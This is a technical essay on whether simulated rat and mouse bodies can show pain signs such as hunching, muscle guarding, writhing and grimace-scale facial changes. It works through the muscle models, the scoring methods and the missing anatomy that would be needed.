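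To test whether the virtual rodent can hunch, a modeler could photograph hunched rats from the side, mark the line of the spine, and fit the model's back to each photograph, as Zhang's team did with their recordings. The modeler should then run the fit twice. In the first run, every spine joint moves freely within its limits, which shows whether the joints can take the posture. In the second, only the tendons move the spine, with gravity and the floor in place. If a hunch passes the first test but fails the second, the skeleton allows it and the shared tendons prevent it. Adding a tendon or a few separate motors could fix this, but the controller would have more commands to learn.

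The virtual rat's back is probably good enough for the rough yes-or-no scoring of hunched posture that most observers use, but it likely can't reproduce a hunch confined to one part of the spine. If a live rat guarded a sore lower back by bending only there, the simulated rat would spread the bend along the whole section that the tendon pulls, and an observer who used the bend's exact position to locate the injury would look in the wrong spot.

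## Muscle-driven mouse models: muscle guarding and writhing

Motors turn the virtual rodent's leg joints, so it can lift a sore paw but has no muscles to tense around the joint. Muscle guarding requires opposing muscles, and writhing, strictly defined, requires abdominal muscles. The most complete muscle-driven rodent models are of the mouse, and biomechanists have assembled them over the past decade from separate studies of the hind leg, the skeleton and the foreleg. These models can tense a leg, but none has abdominal muscles.

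### The hind leg, the skeleton and the foreleg

Charles, Cappellari and colleagues (2016), in *Muscle moment arms and sensitivity analysis of a mouse hindlimb musculoskeletal model*, modeled the hind leg and pelvis of one 24.9-gram female mouse. They soaked the leg in an iodine solution for eight days to make the soft tissue visible in an X-ray scan, then traced the muscles in the images and recorded where each attaches to bone. The model leg turns about three axes at the hip, one at the knee and three at the ankle, so it has seven degrees of freedom.

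Descriptions of this leg list either 39 or 44 muscle-tendon units, and SimTK's download page, *Three-dimensional musculoskeletal model of the mouse hindlimb*, shows both. The leg has 39 muscles but 44 lines of pull. A broad muscle pulls in different directions at different points, so the team gave three lines each to the gluteus and the rear part of the biceps femoris, which adds four. The fifth extra line is the patellar tendon, which isn't a muscle. The tables give the patellar tendon and the tensor fasciae latae, a thin hip muscle, a maximum force of zero, so 42 units can pull, which is the number that matters for guarding.

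Ramalingasetty, Danner and colleagues (2021), in *A Whole-Body Musculoskeletal Model of the Mouse*, attached these 42 units to each hind leg of a complete skeleton with 108 bones and 225 rotational joints. Their mouse measures 16.9 centimeters from head to tail tip, weighs 34.3 grams and is simulated in Bullet, a physics engine similar to MuJoCo. The joints between vertebrae in the neck, back and tail can bend up and down and from side to side. Each foreleg has 17 muscle units, for a total of 118. The spine, belly, neck and face have no muscles, and the team leaves the spinal muscles to future work.

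Without muscles, the jointed back of a standing mouse would sag until its joints passed the end of their range, where the simulated ligaments begin to resist. To prevent this, a user has to add springs or motors along the spine, or lock it. *Adaptive control for hindlimb locomotion in a simulated mouse*, an earlier simulation from 2020, avoided the problem by holding the spine in place while the mouse walked on a treadmill using eight muscles per hind leg.

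The mouse's knee can fold far enough to tuck a paw under the body, which remained an open question for the virtual rodent. With a straight leg as zero, the knee moves between −145 and −40 degrees, so the thigh and shin are 35 degrees apart when it is fully bent. However, Charles and colleagues measured these limits on a leg stripped of soft tissue, so the flesh of a live mouse's thigh and calf may stop the knee sooner.

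The foreleg is the weakest part of the 2021 mouse model. Ramalingasetty and colleagues took its muscle attachments from an atlas of a 14.5-day mouse embryo because they knew of no published attachments for an adult. They also left out the muscles that run from the spine to the shoulder. As a result, only one muscle, the long head of the biceps, turns the shoulder inward, and no muscle turns the forearm palm-down. The model could therefore brace its elbow, but it could not brace its shoulder in every direction.

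Gilmer, Coltman and colleagues, in *A novel biomechanical model of the proximal mouse forelimb predicts muscle activity* (2025), criticize this foreleg model for relying on embryo data and for lacking many of the large muscles that start on the shoulder blade. Some tendons attach only tens of microns apart, so two-dimensional anatomy drawings are little help in placing them. The team made the bodies of two 11-week-old mice transparent, photographed them slice by slice with a thin sheet of light, and traced the muscles by hand. Their model has 21 muscles and four degrees of freedom, three at the shoulder and one at the elbow.

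According to SimTK, the new model has muscles that span the neck, trunk, shoulder and limbs. The muscles that start on the trunk end on the bones of the foreleg and move only that leg, so they are not the trunk muscles missing from the 2021 mouse. The model has no joints in its back, and its shoulder blade stays still.

### How a simulated muscle produces force

All these models use Hill-type muscles, which take their name from the physiologist Archibald Hill. The force along the tendon is usually written as:

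F = F₀ × [a × f_L(l) × f_V(v) + f_P(l)] × cos α

- F₀ is the largest force the muscle can produce at a constant length. Modelers usually estimate it by multiplying the muscle's cross-section by a standard stress, which is 0.3 newtons per square millimeter in the mouse models.
- a is the activation, from 0 for a resting muscle to 1 for a fully active one.
- f_L(l) is the effect of fiber length. It equals 1 at the fiber's best length and falls off when the fiber is shorter or longer.
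- f_V(v) is the effect of speed. It equals 1 when the length is constant, drops towards 0 as the muscle shortens faster, and rises above 1 when something stretches the active muscle.
- f_P(l) is the passive pull of a stretched muscle, which needs no activation. It is close to zero until the fiber passes its best length, then climbs steeply.
- α is the angle between the fibers and the tendon. Only the part of the force that points along the tendon reaches the bone.

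The soleus, a calf muscle that straightens the ankle, has an F₀ of 0.59 newtons and an α of 11 degrees in the 2021 mouse. When half activated and held at its best length, it pulls with a force of 0.59 × 0.5 × cos 11°, or 0.29 newtons.

The tendon also affects the force, although it does not appear in the formula. Both whole-leg models of the mouse treat a muscle and its tendon as one path from bone to bone, and the 2021 mouse gives the tendon a constant length. The fiber's length is whatever remains of the path, so an error in the tendon's length becomes an error in the fiber's. The soleus has a 10.5-millimeter tendon and 4.5-millimeter fibers, so making the tendon 10% too long makes the fibers about 1 millimeter, or 23%, too short.

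Activation also lags behind the nerve's command. Gilmer and colleagues took their muscle model from De Groote and colleagues, whose *Evaluation of Direct Collocation Optimal Control Problem Formulations* (2016) gives time constants for human legs of 15 milliseconds for switching on and 60 milliseconds for switching off. Unlike a torque actuator, a simulated muscle therefore can't jump between rest and full force in one time step.

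### Muscle guarding at the ankle

Suppose the mouse has hurt its ankle and braces it with two muscles. The soleus pulls the foot down and the tibialis anterior, on the front of the shin, pulls it up. Each pulls with 0.5 newtons at an illustrative distance of 1 millimeter from the joint's axis. The net torque is 1 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so the foot doesn't move.

The two muscles need very different activations to do this. If the fibers of both are at 80% of their optimal length, the tibialis anterior, which can pull with up to 2.4 newtons, needs an activation of about 0.24, and the much weaker soleus needs about 0.95.

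Now an examiner pushes the foot up by 10 degrees, which stretches the soleus by 0.17 millimeters, or 4% of its fiber length, and shortens the tibialis anterior by the same distance. On a typical force-length curve, the soleus then pulls with about 0.52 newtons and the tibialis anterior with 0.49. The difference turns the foot back down with a torque of about 0.03 newton-millimeters. Muscle force also depends on speed, so if the push takes a tenth of a second, the stretched muscle gains roughly 15% in force and the shortening one loses about as much, which brings the resistance to around 0.15 newton-millimeters while the foot is moving.

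This torque is small, equivalent to the weight of one gram on a toe 15 millimeters from the joint. Live muscle resists tiny stretches more strongly because the protein links already pulling inside its fibers behave like springs. The Hill equation leaves this out, so a guarded leg in a simulation will probably feel softer than a real one.

The table compares the braced ankle with a relaxed one, and with an ankle that a torque actuator drives.

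| Ankle | Net torque | Resistance to a quick 10-degree push | What an examiner can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscles, relaxed | 0 | Almost none | Activations near 0 |
| Muscles, guarding | 0 | About 0.15 newton-millimeters | Activations of 0.95 and 0.24 |
| Torque actuator, relaxed | 0 | None | Command of 0 |
| Torque actuator, told to guard | 0 | None | Command of 0 |

The last two rows are identical, so no recording of the body could reveal the command to brace. The command would still exist in the brain model, but it could be detected only there.

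Tensing both muscles doesn't always stiffen a simulated joint. The soleus in the example pulls harder when stretched because its fibers are shorter than their best length, the length at which they produce the most active force. Beyond that length, stretching reduces active force. If both muscles started there, a slow push would weaken the muscle resisting it and strengthen the one aiding it, so bracing would make the joint less stable unless the passive pull made up for it. Most leg muscles in the 2021 mouse work on both sides of their best length as the joints move. Which side they are on depends on the length at which the tendon starts to transmit force, which Ramalingasetty and colleagues say experimenters can't measure directly. A modeler can test whether a joint can guard by setting it to the angle of interest, raising both activations in steps, and applying a small known torque at each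 step. The joint can guard if it gives way less as the activations rise.

### Reading activation instead of movement

The strongest reason to give a simulated animal muscles is that an examiner can see them activate even when the animal is still. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best methods for live mice record three or four of the more than 25 foreleg muscles at once. In a simulation, an examiner can read the activation of every muscle at every time step, without electrodes disturbing the animal.

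These readings can be evidence about pain only if the brain model produces the activations. Researchers often instead film a movement and then calculate which activations could have produced it. Gilmer and colleagues did this for mice reaching with a forepaw, searching for activations that reproduced the reach while following an optimality rule. They compared the result with recordings from the biceps and two parts of the triceps. The patterns matched well, and the match improved as the mice became more skilled.

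The improvement suggests that unpracticed mice used their muscles in ways further from the calculated optimum. A mouse that tenses a sore leg also departs from the optimum, because bracing takes effort and produces no movement. If a researcher filmed a guarding mouse standing still and ran the same kind of calculation, the solution requiring the least effort would hold the mouse up with as little opposing force as possible. The results would then show no guarding, even though the simulated body had all the muscles for it.

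An emulated brain would avoid this problem if its motor neurons drove the muscles directly, but their spikes would have to be converted into the smoothly varying number between 0 and 1 that a Hill-type muscle model takes as input. *Towards in-silico robotic post-stroke rehabilitation for mice* (2020) simulated a mouse foreleg with one opposing pair of muscles at the shoulder and another at the elbow, and used a spiking model of the spinal cord to control them. The spinal cord model produced an activation for each muscle and received the muscle's length and speed through a model of its stretch sensors. According to *JiSuJi, a virtual muscle for small animal simulations, accurately predicts force*, current muscle models cannot take natural recordings of single motor units as input. A poor conversion from spikes to activation could blur the steady, low-level tension that guarding involves.

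High activation in opposing muscles doesn't prove guarding either. Ramalingasetty and colleagues point out that using several muscles together can steady a joint in directions other than the one in which it moves, and a healthy mouse presumably does this all the time. As with limping, a fair test would compare the sore joint with the same joint before the injury and with the matching joint on the other side.

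No mouse model has abdominal muscles, so a simulated mouse cannot show the best-known example of muscle guarding, the tensed belly after abdominal surgery. It could still brace a sore ankle.

### What the acetic acid test counts

The same problem is worse for writhing, because the belly takes part in the movement. In the acetic acid test, pharmacologists usually wait about five minutes after the injection and then count writhes for 10 or 20 minutes. In *Antinociceptive and Anti-Inflammatory Effects of Syringic Acid*, for example, the dose was 0.1 milliliters of a 0.6% solution per 10 grams of body weight, or a quarter of a milliliter for a 25-gram mouse.

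Laboratories define and count writhes differently. *Anti-inflammatory and analgesic activities of solvent fractions of the leaves of Moringa* requires the abdomen and at least one hind leg to stretch at the same time. *Lornoxicam controlled release transdermal gel patch* lists a stretch, tension to one side, extension of the hind legs, a contraction that brings the belly to the floor, and a twist of the trunk, and counts any writhing as a positive response. In *Synthesis, characterization, molecular docking, analgesic, antiplatelet and anticoagulant effects of dibenzylidene ketone*, observers counted two half writhes as one full writhe.

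The totals vary just as much. Untreated rats in the lornoxicam study writhed 16 times on average after a 1% solution. In *An in vivo evaluation of anti-inflammatory, analgesic and anti-pyretic activities*, untreated mice writhed 83 times after a 3% solution. There is no normal number of writhes that an emulated mouse ought to reach, so researchers compare groups instead:

% inhibition = 100 × (control count − treated count) / control count

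In the lornoxicam study, the standard drug cut the number of writhes from 16 to 8.5, a 47% reduction. In the study with 83 writhes, ibuprofen cut the number to 23.5, a reduction of about 72%.

The writhing test has well-known false positives: muscle relaxants, sedatives and some antihistamines lower the count without relieving pain. A mouse on a muscle relaxant may hurt as much as before but be unable to contract its abdomen properly. A simulated mouse without abdominal muscles resembles an extreme version of that animal, and would score as pain-free on any count that required a contraction. Its control count would also be zero, and because the formula for a drug's effect divides by the control count, the test couldn't show whether a simulated painkiller worked.

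*Evaluation of Phytochemistry and Pharmacological Properties of Alnus nitida* describes the writhing test as relatively reliable in mice but more limited in rats, because experimenters can't give the irritant again at short intervals and repeated doses may injure the abdominal organs. A simulation could repeat the test from an identical starting state as often as needed, but the simulated mice have no organs for acid to irritate, so the modeler would have to stimulate the neurons that carry signals from the abdomen.

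### Checking the mouse bodies for a writhe

The broadest definition of a writhe includes five movements. The table shows which of them each mouse body allows.

| Part of the writhe | Whole-body mouse (2021) | Hind leg (2016) | Foreleg (2025) | Treadmill mouse (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal muscles contract | No such muscles | No such muscles | No such muscles | No such muscles |
| Trunk lengthens | Only by straightening a curved back | No trunk joints | No trunk joints | Spine held in place |
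| Belly touches the floor | Only if the user adds a belly surface | No belly | No belly | Spine held in place |
| Hind legs extend | Yes | Yes, one leg | No hind legs | Yes |
| Trunk twists | No twisting joints | No trunk joints | No trunk joints | Spine held in place |

The whole-body mouse comes closest. If all 13 chest and six lower-back vertebrae bent as far as their joints allow, the back would curve through about 100 degrees. A 50-millimeter stretch of spine curved that far measures 44 millimeters from end to end, so straightening it would lengthen the trunk by 6 millimeters. But the model has no muscle that can straighten its back. In a live mouse, the psoas major runs from the lower spine to the thigh, but in both models it starts on the pelvis, so it bends the hip without pulling on the back.

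The legs could straighten the back by pushing the forepaws and hind paws apart. If a user gives the 2021 mouse a belly surface and leaves its back limp, its trunk will stretch when it extends its hind legs, and its belly may sink to the floor. On video, this would meet several parts of the lornoxicam study's definition of a writhe. An examiner could therefore count a writhe when the mouse merely stretched or its hind legs slipped backwards, with no pain signal anywhere in its brain model. The examiner could rule this out by counting writhes only if the same mouse stays still when the signal from the abdomen is absent.

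Modelers represent a muscle as a chain of straight segments between bones, which suits a leg muscle better than the wide, thin sheets of the abdominal wall. A strip of belly muscle 10 millimeters wide and half a millimeter thick, for example, has a cross-section of 5 square millimeters and could pull with roughly 1.5 newtons. If it ran from the ribs to the pelvis, it would shorten the underside of the mouse and curl the trunk, whereas a writhing mouse lengthens. In a live mouse, the lengthening may come from back muscles, or from muscles around the belly that squeeze its contents and make it longer and narrower. A trunk built from rigid segments has no contents to squeeze, so the modeler would need back muscles, a soft belly or both to reproduce the lengthening.

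No simulated rodent body published by October 2026 appears to have muscles in its trunk. *Mus siliconus* (Oota, Yokota and Mori, 2026), a position paper, proposes a whole-body "digital twin" of the mouse that would simulate neural activity, muscles and touch together, with the 2021 mouse as the foundation for its muscles. The team would combine X-ray scans of the bones with color photographs of slices about 25 microns apart and fluorescent images of the tendons. This imaging plan is more relevant to writhing than the simulation is, because slices through the whole body would include the abdominal wall and could give modelers the attachment points they lack.

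### The price of muscles

Ramalingasetty and colleagues knew of no published measurements of the foreleg muscles that attach to the shoulder blade or spine in either mice or rats. Modeling the muscles of one hind leg takes at least 420 numbers, because each of its 42 muscle units has four force parameters and at least two attachment points with three coordinates each. With torque actuators, the same leg takes only seven numbers, one for the strength of each motor.

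Many of the muscle parameters in these models are uncertain, and errors in them change the result. Ramalingasetty's team varied each force parameter by 10% and each attachment point by half a millimeter in every direction. For muscles that cross the ankle, the torque depended mostly on tendon length, which nobody can measure directly. *The impacts of muscle-specific force-velocity properties on predictions of mouse muscle function* added the opposite hind leg to the 2016 model and fitted it to 11 mice, but used measured force-velocity curves for only two muscles, the soleus and a toe extensor.

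Training a controller also becomes harder, because it has to send 42 commands to a leg instead of seven. Zhang and colleagues trained five bodies to imitate recorded movement. Only the mouse arm and the worm have muscles, while the rat, fruit fly and stick insect have torque actuators. *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) presents a separate model of the fly's legs that includes muscles. Some researchers use fewer muscles to make the problem simpler. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) uses nine muscles to drive a mouse foreleg.

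Current computers could probably handle a simulated mouse with trunk muscles. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* describes a simulated human body with 416 muscles and 123 joints, more than three times as many muscles as the 2021 mouse has. The team trained its controllers on 8,192 parallel simulations for 4.9 billion time steps, and the simulated people walked much like the recorded ones. *Motion Tracking with Muscles* (2025) describes similar work on a dog, with muscles modeled from detailed three-dimensional shapes. Simulating a mouse with a few dozen extra muscles in its belly and back would be a smaller problem than simulating the human body, but someone would first have to measure where those muscles attach and how hard they pull.

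## Grimace scales and rodent bodies without facial muscles

Neither the virtual rodent nor any of the mouse models has the facial muscles that produce a grimace, so a simulated rat's or mouse's face would look the same whether or not its emulated brain was sending the commands for one. Observers score grimaces from still photographs, so a simulated face would also have to be rendered accurately, as well as move correctly.

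### The mouse and rat grimace scales

Jeffrey Mogil's laboratory at McGill University introduced the mouse grimace scale in 2010. The team filmed mice in small clear cubicles for half an hour, injected dilute acetic acid into the belly, and filmed them for another half hour. They took still frames from the video, choosing moments after the injection when the mouse was writhing, and cropped out the body. Specialists in human facial expressions of pain compared the pictures and picked out five action units. *The Rat Grimace Scale* (Sotocinal, Sorge and colleagues, 2011) adapted the method to rats, which pain researchers use more often than mice.

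| Part of the face | Mouse in pain | Rat in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Narrowed, closed or squeezed shut | Narrowed, closed or squeezed shut |
| Nose | Skin on the bridge bulges | Bridge flattens and lengthens |
| Cheeks | Area between eye and whiskers bulges | Normal bulge flattens |
| Ears | Pulled apart and back | Fold, curl and angle forwards or outwards |
| Whiskers | Move back against the face or forwards, and may clump | Move forwards and bunch |

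The mouse scale worked fairly well on rats, but the nose and cheeks changed in the opposite direction. A mouse's nose and cheeks are smooth until pain makes them bulge, whereas a rat's normally bulge, and pain flattens them. In rats the nose and cheeks always seemed to flatten together, so Sotocinal's team scores them as one action unit, for a total of four. A modeler who gave a simulated rat the face of a mouse in pain would get the nose and cheeks backwards.

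A coder scores each action unit 0, 1 or 2. A 0 means the coder is confident the change is absent, a 1 means the change is moderate or the coder can't decide, and a 2 means the change is obvious. In the mouse study, coders did not score features they could not see, and they gave a photograph no overall score if more than two of the five features were hidden.

Suppose a coder rates a photograph of a rat after surgery and gives the eyes 2, the nose and cheeks 1, the ears 2 and the whiskers 1. The photograph's score is the average, (2 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. Ten such photographs, one for every three minutes of a half-hour video, average 1.2. Ten from before the operation average 0.3, so the rat's grimace score has risen by 0.9. The earlier average is subtracted because healthy rats don't score zero. In the McGill rats, pain raised the scores to between two and four times their starting level.

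### Accuracy and time course

The McGill researchers tested whether people could tell from a photograph alone that a mouse was in pain. Seven coders, who did not know which half of the video each picture came from, were right 72% of the time on average, and a coder with a year's experience reached 81%. Accuracy rose to 97% with high-definition cameras, although according to Sotocinal's paper, that result came from a single scorer, Sotocinal herself. Reliability between coders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

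For rats, the coders' average accuracy was 81.6%, and individual coders ranged from 76% to 87.5%. They mistook a rat in pain for a healthy one in 10.3% of all judgments and made the opposite mistake in 8.2%. Half of the photographs showed rats in pain, so these figures imply that the coders recognized about 79% of those rats and wrongly saw pain in about 16% of the others. The ratio of the two rates shows how much one verdict is worth:

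79.4 / 16.4 ≈ 4.8

A verdict of "pain" on one photograph therefore multiplies the odds that the rat is in pain by almost five, and a verdict of "no pain" divides them by about four (20.6 / 83.6 ≈ 0.25). An examiner who initially thought pain and no pain equally likely would put the probability of pain at 83% after a "pain" verdict and 20% after a "no pain" verdict. The scale may be more accurate than these figures suggest, because some rats in the "pain" pictures may not have been hurting at that moment, as Sotocinal and colleagues point out.

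The grimace lasts for hours or days, depending on the injury. Rats injected in the paw with an inflammatory substance scored above baseline at 4, 6, 24 and 48 hours, and all were back to normal by the seventh day. After an injection into the knee, the increase was clear only at 3 hours and had gone by 12. After abdominal surgery, rats grimaced at 1, 4 and 6 hours but not at 12. Higher doses of morphine reduced the grimace more, and about 0.8 milligrams per kilogram produced half of the maximum effect.

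Very brief pain and very long-lasting pain often don't show on the face. The McGill group compared 14 tests in mice and found the clearest grimaces when pain lasted from about ten minutes to several hours. Clamping or heating the tail did not reliably produce a grimace, and neither did nerve injuries that the team checked 1, 7 and 14 days after surgery. Li and colleagues do include nerve injury among the conditions where grimace scales are sensitive, but they also say that facial changes often fade within about 48 hours while the pain continues. An emulated mouse with a long-standing nerve injury might therefore show no grimace even if its face were simulated perfectly.

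The face can also reveal pain that other signs miss. When the McGill team injected an irritant called zymosan into mice's paws, acetaminophen more than halved the grimace scores but did not measurably change how readily the mice withdrew a paw from a filament. The team also destroyed the rostral anterior insula, a part of the cortex that in people is active during pain with a strong emotional component. Four mice with this damage grimaced less after the acid injection but writhed as much as before. The team suggested that the grimace may reflect the unpleasantness of pain, which would make it especially interesting in an emulated brain. But four mice are too few to confirm this, and damage to two other regions linked to the emotional side of pain, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala, had no effect on the face.

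### Other causes of a pained face

Sleeping, grooming and sick mice show some of the same facial features as mice in pain, and the McGill group advises coders not to score photographs of them. Holding a mouse in a restraining device also raised its score before anything painful happened. Researchers at Newcastle University reported that brief anesthesia with isoflurane gas can raise a mouse's score without any surgery, and that healthy mice of different strains have different baseline scores.

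In the rat study, the animals received isoflurane before the knee injections and the abdominal surgery, so some of the grimacing one hour after surgery could have been an after-effect of the gas. The paw injection is better evidence because the rats grimaced after it and Sotocinal et al. report no anesthetic for it.

Rats also push their whiskers forward when they are not in pain. *Whisker-Mediated Touch System in Rodents* describes foveal whisking, in which a rat thrusts its whiskers forward into a dense group and sweeps them through small angles 15 to 25 times a second, for half a second to a second. In a still photograph, this could look very much like the forward, bunched whiskers of a rat in pain. Someone examining a simulated rat could avoid this confusion by checking its whisker angles over several minutes, because a posture that lasts only one second is probably exploration.

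Scoring thousands of photographs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Sotocinal's team wrote a program that searched each video frame for an eye and an ear, then kept the three frames with the least motion from every three minutes of video. A person picked one of the three, and people still did the scoring. Arnold, Ramakrishnan and colleagues built a system to automate the scoring for rats in *An automated rat grimace scale for the assessment of pain* (2023) because they knew of no computer vision model that did so. The McGill scales were developed on white animals, and in 2024 a group at the University of North Carolina released software for scoring black-coated mice. *PainSeeker* (2025) describes a deep-learning method meant to score a rat's face whichever way its head is turned.

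Some parts of grimace scoring would be easier with a simulated rat. A virtual camera fixed to its head would always have a clear view of the face, so nobody would need to search for usable frames or correct for the angle. But a network trained on photographs of real rats may respond unpredictably to a computer-generated one. Before using an automated scorer, researchers would have to test it on rendered faces that copy photographs with known scores.

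### Muscles and tissue behind each action unit

*On the Cranial Nerves* reports 20 facial muscles in the rat. They are flatter and thinner than limb muscles, according to *Selective Denervation of the Facial Dermato-Muscular Complex in the Rat*, and many pull on skin or cartilage instead of moving a joint.

Mammals in general have a ring of muscle, the orbicularis oculi, that narrows the eye. *The composition and initial evaluation of a grimace scale in ferrets* lists the ferret's facial muscles and what each does. In ferrets, which aren't rodents, the ring closes the eye mainly by lowering the upper lid, and another muscle pulls the outer corner of the eye backwards.

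The muscles around the nose and whiskers are better known because neuroscientists study how rodents explore by touch. *Circuits in the Ventral Medulla That Phase-Lock Motoneurons for Coordinated Sniffing* (Deschênes, Kurnikova and colleagues, 2016) describes small muscles that loop around the base of each whisker and swing it forward. Two larger muscles, the nasolabialis and maxillolabialis, pull the whole whisker pad back, and the nasolabialis profundus pulls it forward and opens the nostrils. Another muscle raises the tip of the nose or bends it to one side.

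The nasolabialis profundus might contribute to the rat's pain face, in which the whiskers move forward and the nose lengthens, but neither McGill study recorded muscle activity. The muscle also contracts each time the rat inhales, and it moves the whisker pad forward mainly when breathing becomes faster or deeper. A simulated rat that had just run across its enclosure might therefore show part of a grimace from breathing hard rather than from pain.

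The bulging nose and cheeks of a mouse in pain are harder to trace to particular muscles. In ferrets, one muscle lifts the upper lip and wrinkles the skin of the nose, and a similar action in mice could produce the bulge on the bridge of the nose. The levator auris longus, an ear muscle, is a large, thin sheet in the rat. In the ferret, a small muscle draws the ear forward by pulling on cartilage near the ear's base. A rat's ears fold or curl when it is in pain, so they also have to be flexible.

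| Action unit | What produces it in a live animal | Virtual rodent | Whole-body mouse (2021) | Simulated whisker arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Ring muscle and eyelids | No | No | No |
| Nose and cheeks | Nose and whisker-pad muscles, soft skin | No, skin is cosmetic | No | No |
| Ears | Flat muscles pulling on cartilage | No | No | No |
| Whiskers | Muscles around each whisker and across the pad | No | No | Partly |

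The virtual rodent's skin is only cosmetic, so its face does not move relative to the skull, apart from any jaw movement. The hind-leg and foreleg mouse models have no face to score.

A face that cannot move can still receive a grimace score, but the score is misleading. Suppose an artist gave a simulated rat wide-open eyes, upright ears, relaxed whiskers and a smooth snout without the crease between the cheek and the whisker pad. On the rat scale, the smooth snout looks like severe flattening, so a coder might give the photograph (0 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The score would be 0.5 before and after an injury, with or without morphine. On the mouse scale, the same snout would look healthy and the face would score 0. On either scale, the score is the same whether or not the emulated brain is in the state that makes a live rat grimace. The ratio that was 4.8 for a live rat is therefore exactly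 1, and the examiner learns nothing about that state from the score.

On the mouse scale, a score of 0 means that the coder is confident the change is absent, and nobody can be confident of that for an ear that cannot move. A missing part of the face is more like a hidden one, which gets no score. Since more than two hidden features void the photograph, coders would give the virtual rodent no grimace score at all. The same would be true of a body whose whiskers were the only facial feature that could move.

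### Whisker arrays

Several research groups have built detailed simulations of a rat's whiskers, mostly to study touch. *WHISKiT Physics*, published in 2021 by Mitra Hartmann's SeNSE Lab at Northwestern University, describes a model with 56 whiskers, each a chain of 20 cone-shaped links joined by 19 springs that can bend in two directions. Each whisker therefore has 38 degrees of freedom, and the whole array has 2,128, about 29 times as many as the entire virtual rodent. Most of this detail is for calculating the forces at the base of each whisker when it touches something.

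This model can show whisker change if someone sets the whisker angles. Equations for normal whisking move the base of each whisker, but the user can also make the whiskers follow movements recorded from a live animal. A modeler could therefore hold all the whiskers forward and bring them together, and a coder looking at the picture might well score them 2.

An emulated brain could not easily control the model's whiskers, because the model has no muscles for motor neurons to command. Its equations accept only descriptions of a whisking movement, so a brain model would have to express its pain through those descriptions. Playing back a recording of the whiskers of a real rat in pain would look right, but it would reveal nothing about the emulated brain.

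Models of the whisker muscles come closer. Each of these small muscles loops around the lower end of one whisker's follicle, the pocket of tissue that holds its root, and attaches near the top of the follicle behind it. When the muscle shortens, it pulls the lower end of the front follicle backwards, and the whisker pivots at the skin so that its visible part swings forward. If the follicle is 3 millimeters deep and its lower end moves back 1 millimeter, the whisker tilts about 19 degrees, and the tip of a 40-millimeter whisker moves about 14 millimeters. A very small contraction can therefore make a change that is easy to see in a photograph.

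*Tactile Modulation of Whisking via the Brainstem Loop* models the 29 large whiskers on one side of the face. Most are attached to two looping muscles, and each also has two muscles that pull it back and one that pulls it forward. *Biomechanical simplification of the motor control of whisking*, a 2025 preprint, uses three-dimensional reconstructions of the anatomy to simulate 33 looping muscles and examines what happens when they all receive the same command. Northwestern Engineering's *How geometry shapes body movements when dozens of muscles act together* (2026) explains the motivation for this kind of work. The whiskers differ so much in length, thickness and position that a coordinated sweep would seem to need a different command for each one, unless the shape of the array helps coordinate them.

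If an equal command to every whisker muscle moves the whiskers forward and bunches them, a simple signal from the brain would be enough to produce the whisker change seen in the grimace. If the whiskers spread apart instead, the pained posture needs a more complicated command, and a model that drives the whole array with one number could not produce it. A modeler could test this by running the simulation with equal commands and comparing the result with photographs of rats in pain.

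These muscles would also give an emulated brain a natural place to connect to the body. The motor neurons for the face lie in a brainstem cluster called the facial nucleus, where separate groups serve the looping muscles and the muscles that pull the pad forward or back. Deschênes and colleagues describe evidence that a steady input to these neurons sets how far forward the whiskers go, while a rhythmic circuit repeatedly interrupts it to produce the sweeps. Pain might hold the whiskers forward through the steady input with the rhythm switched off, though this is speculation. An emulation of only the cortex would have no facial nucleus and could not connect this way.

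To show whisker change, the virtual rodent probably needs whiskers that move more than it needs the whisker sensation that Merel and colleagues acknowledge it lacks. Deschênes and colleagues note that rats that have lost both their sense of smell and the feeling in their whiskers still sniff and whisk fairly normally. *WHISKiT Physics* and the 2021 mouse both run in the Bullet physics engine, so combining them might be straightforward, although someone would have to replace the rat's whiskers with a mouse's. The combined model would still have a rigid nose, fixed ears and eyes that never close.

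### Building a face that can grimace

The simpler of two ways to build a face borrows from computer animation and uses MuJoCo's display skin, which bends with the segments underneath it. A modeler could add small segments for the eyelids and ears, hinge them to the skull, and place a few sliding segments under the cheeks and the bridge of the nose to push the skin outwards. Six new motors on each side might be enough, which would raise the rat's total from 38 to 50.

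A face made this way can take the shape of a grimace, but its motors do not correspond to the muscles of a live rat. The modeler would have to decide how activity in the emulated facial nucleus makes the cheek bulge, and that decision could easily determine the result in advance. For example, if the modeler linked the cheek motor to whichever neurons became most active after an injury, the cheek would bulge after every injury by design.

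The expensive way is to simulate the flesh. The modeler divides the skin, fat and muscle into many thousands of tiny tetrahedra and gives each an elastic law, so that it resists a change in shape. Elements that belong to a muscle also pull along the direction of their fibers:

tension = a × T₀ × f(λ) + p(λ)

Here, a is the activation (from 0 to 1), T₀ is the greatest tension the muscle can produce, and λ is the fibers' current length divided by their resting length. The functions f and p describe how active and passive tension depend on λ, much as in a Hill-type muscle. At each step, the computer either finds the positions at which the forces on every corner of the tetrahedra balance, or moves each corner according to the net force on it.

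The main advantage of modeling muscle as a solid is that bulges appear without anyone drawing them. Flesh hardly changes in volume when it deforms, so a muscle that shortens must also thicken. If a block of cheek muscle shortens by 20%, its cross-section grows by 25%, which makes it about 12% thicker, or roughly half a millimeter on a muscle 4 millimeters thick. A Hill-type muscle can't bulge because it is modeled as a line that carries force and has no thickness.

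Resolution matters when a bulge is only half a millimeter deep. If a photograph 640 pixels wide covers 90 millimeters, the bulge is between three and four pixels deep, compared with about ten in a photograph 1,920 pixels wide. The McGill team used cameras with these two resolutions, which may help explain why accuracy improved so much. A simulated face would need enough detail for a coder to see the wrinkle around a squeezed eye and the crease beside the whisker pad, and fur that didn't hide them. White fur would be the safest choice because the coders who validated the scales looked at white mice and rats.

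Computer scientists have shown that simulated muscles can animate a human face. In 1990, Demetri Terzopoulos and Keith Waters published a face made of layers of springs, with simulated muscles that pulled on the skin from below. In 2005, Eftychios Sifakis, Igor Neverov and Ronald Fedkiw at Stanford University built a far more detailed face from scans of a living man, with 32 muscles embedded in soft tissue. They recorded the movements of markers on his skin and computed the muscle activations that would reproduce them. The same procedure could in principle find the activations behind a rat's grimace, if someone first tracked enough points on the faces of rats in pain.

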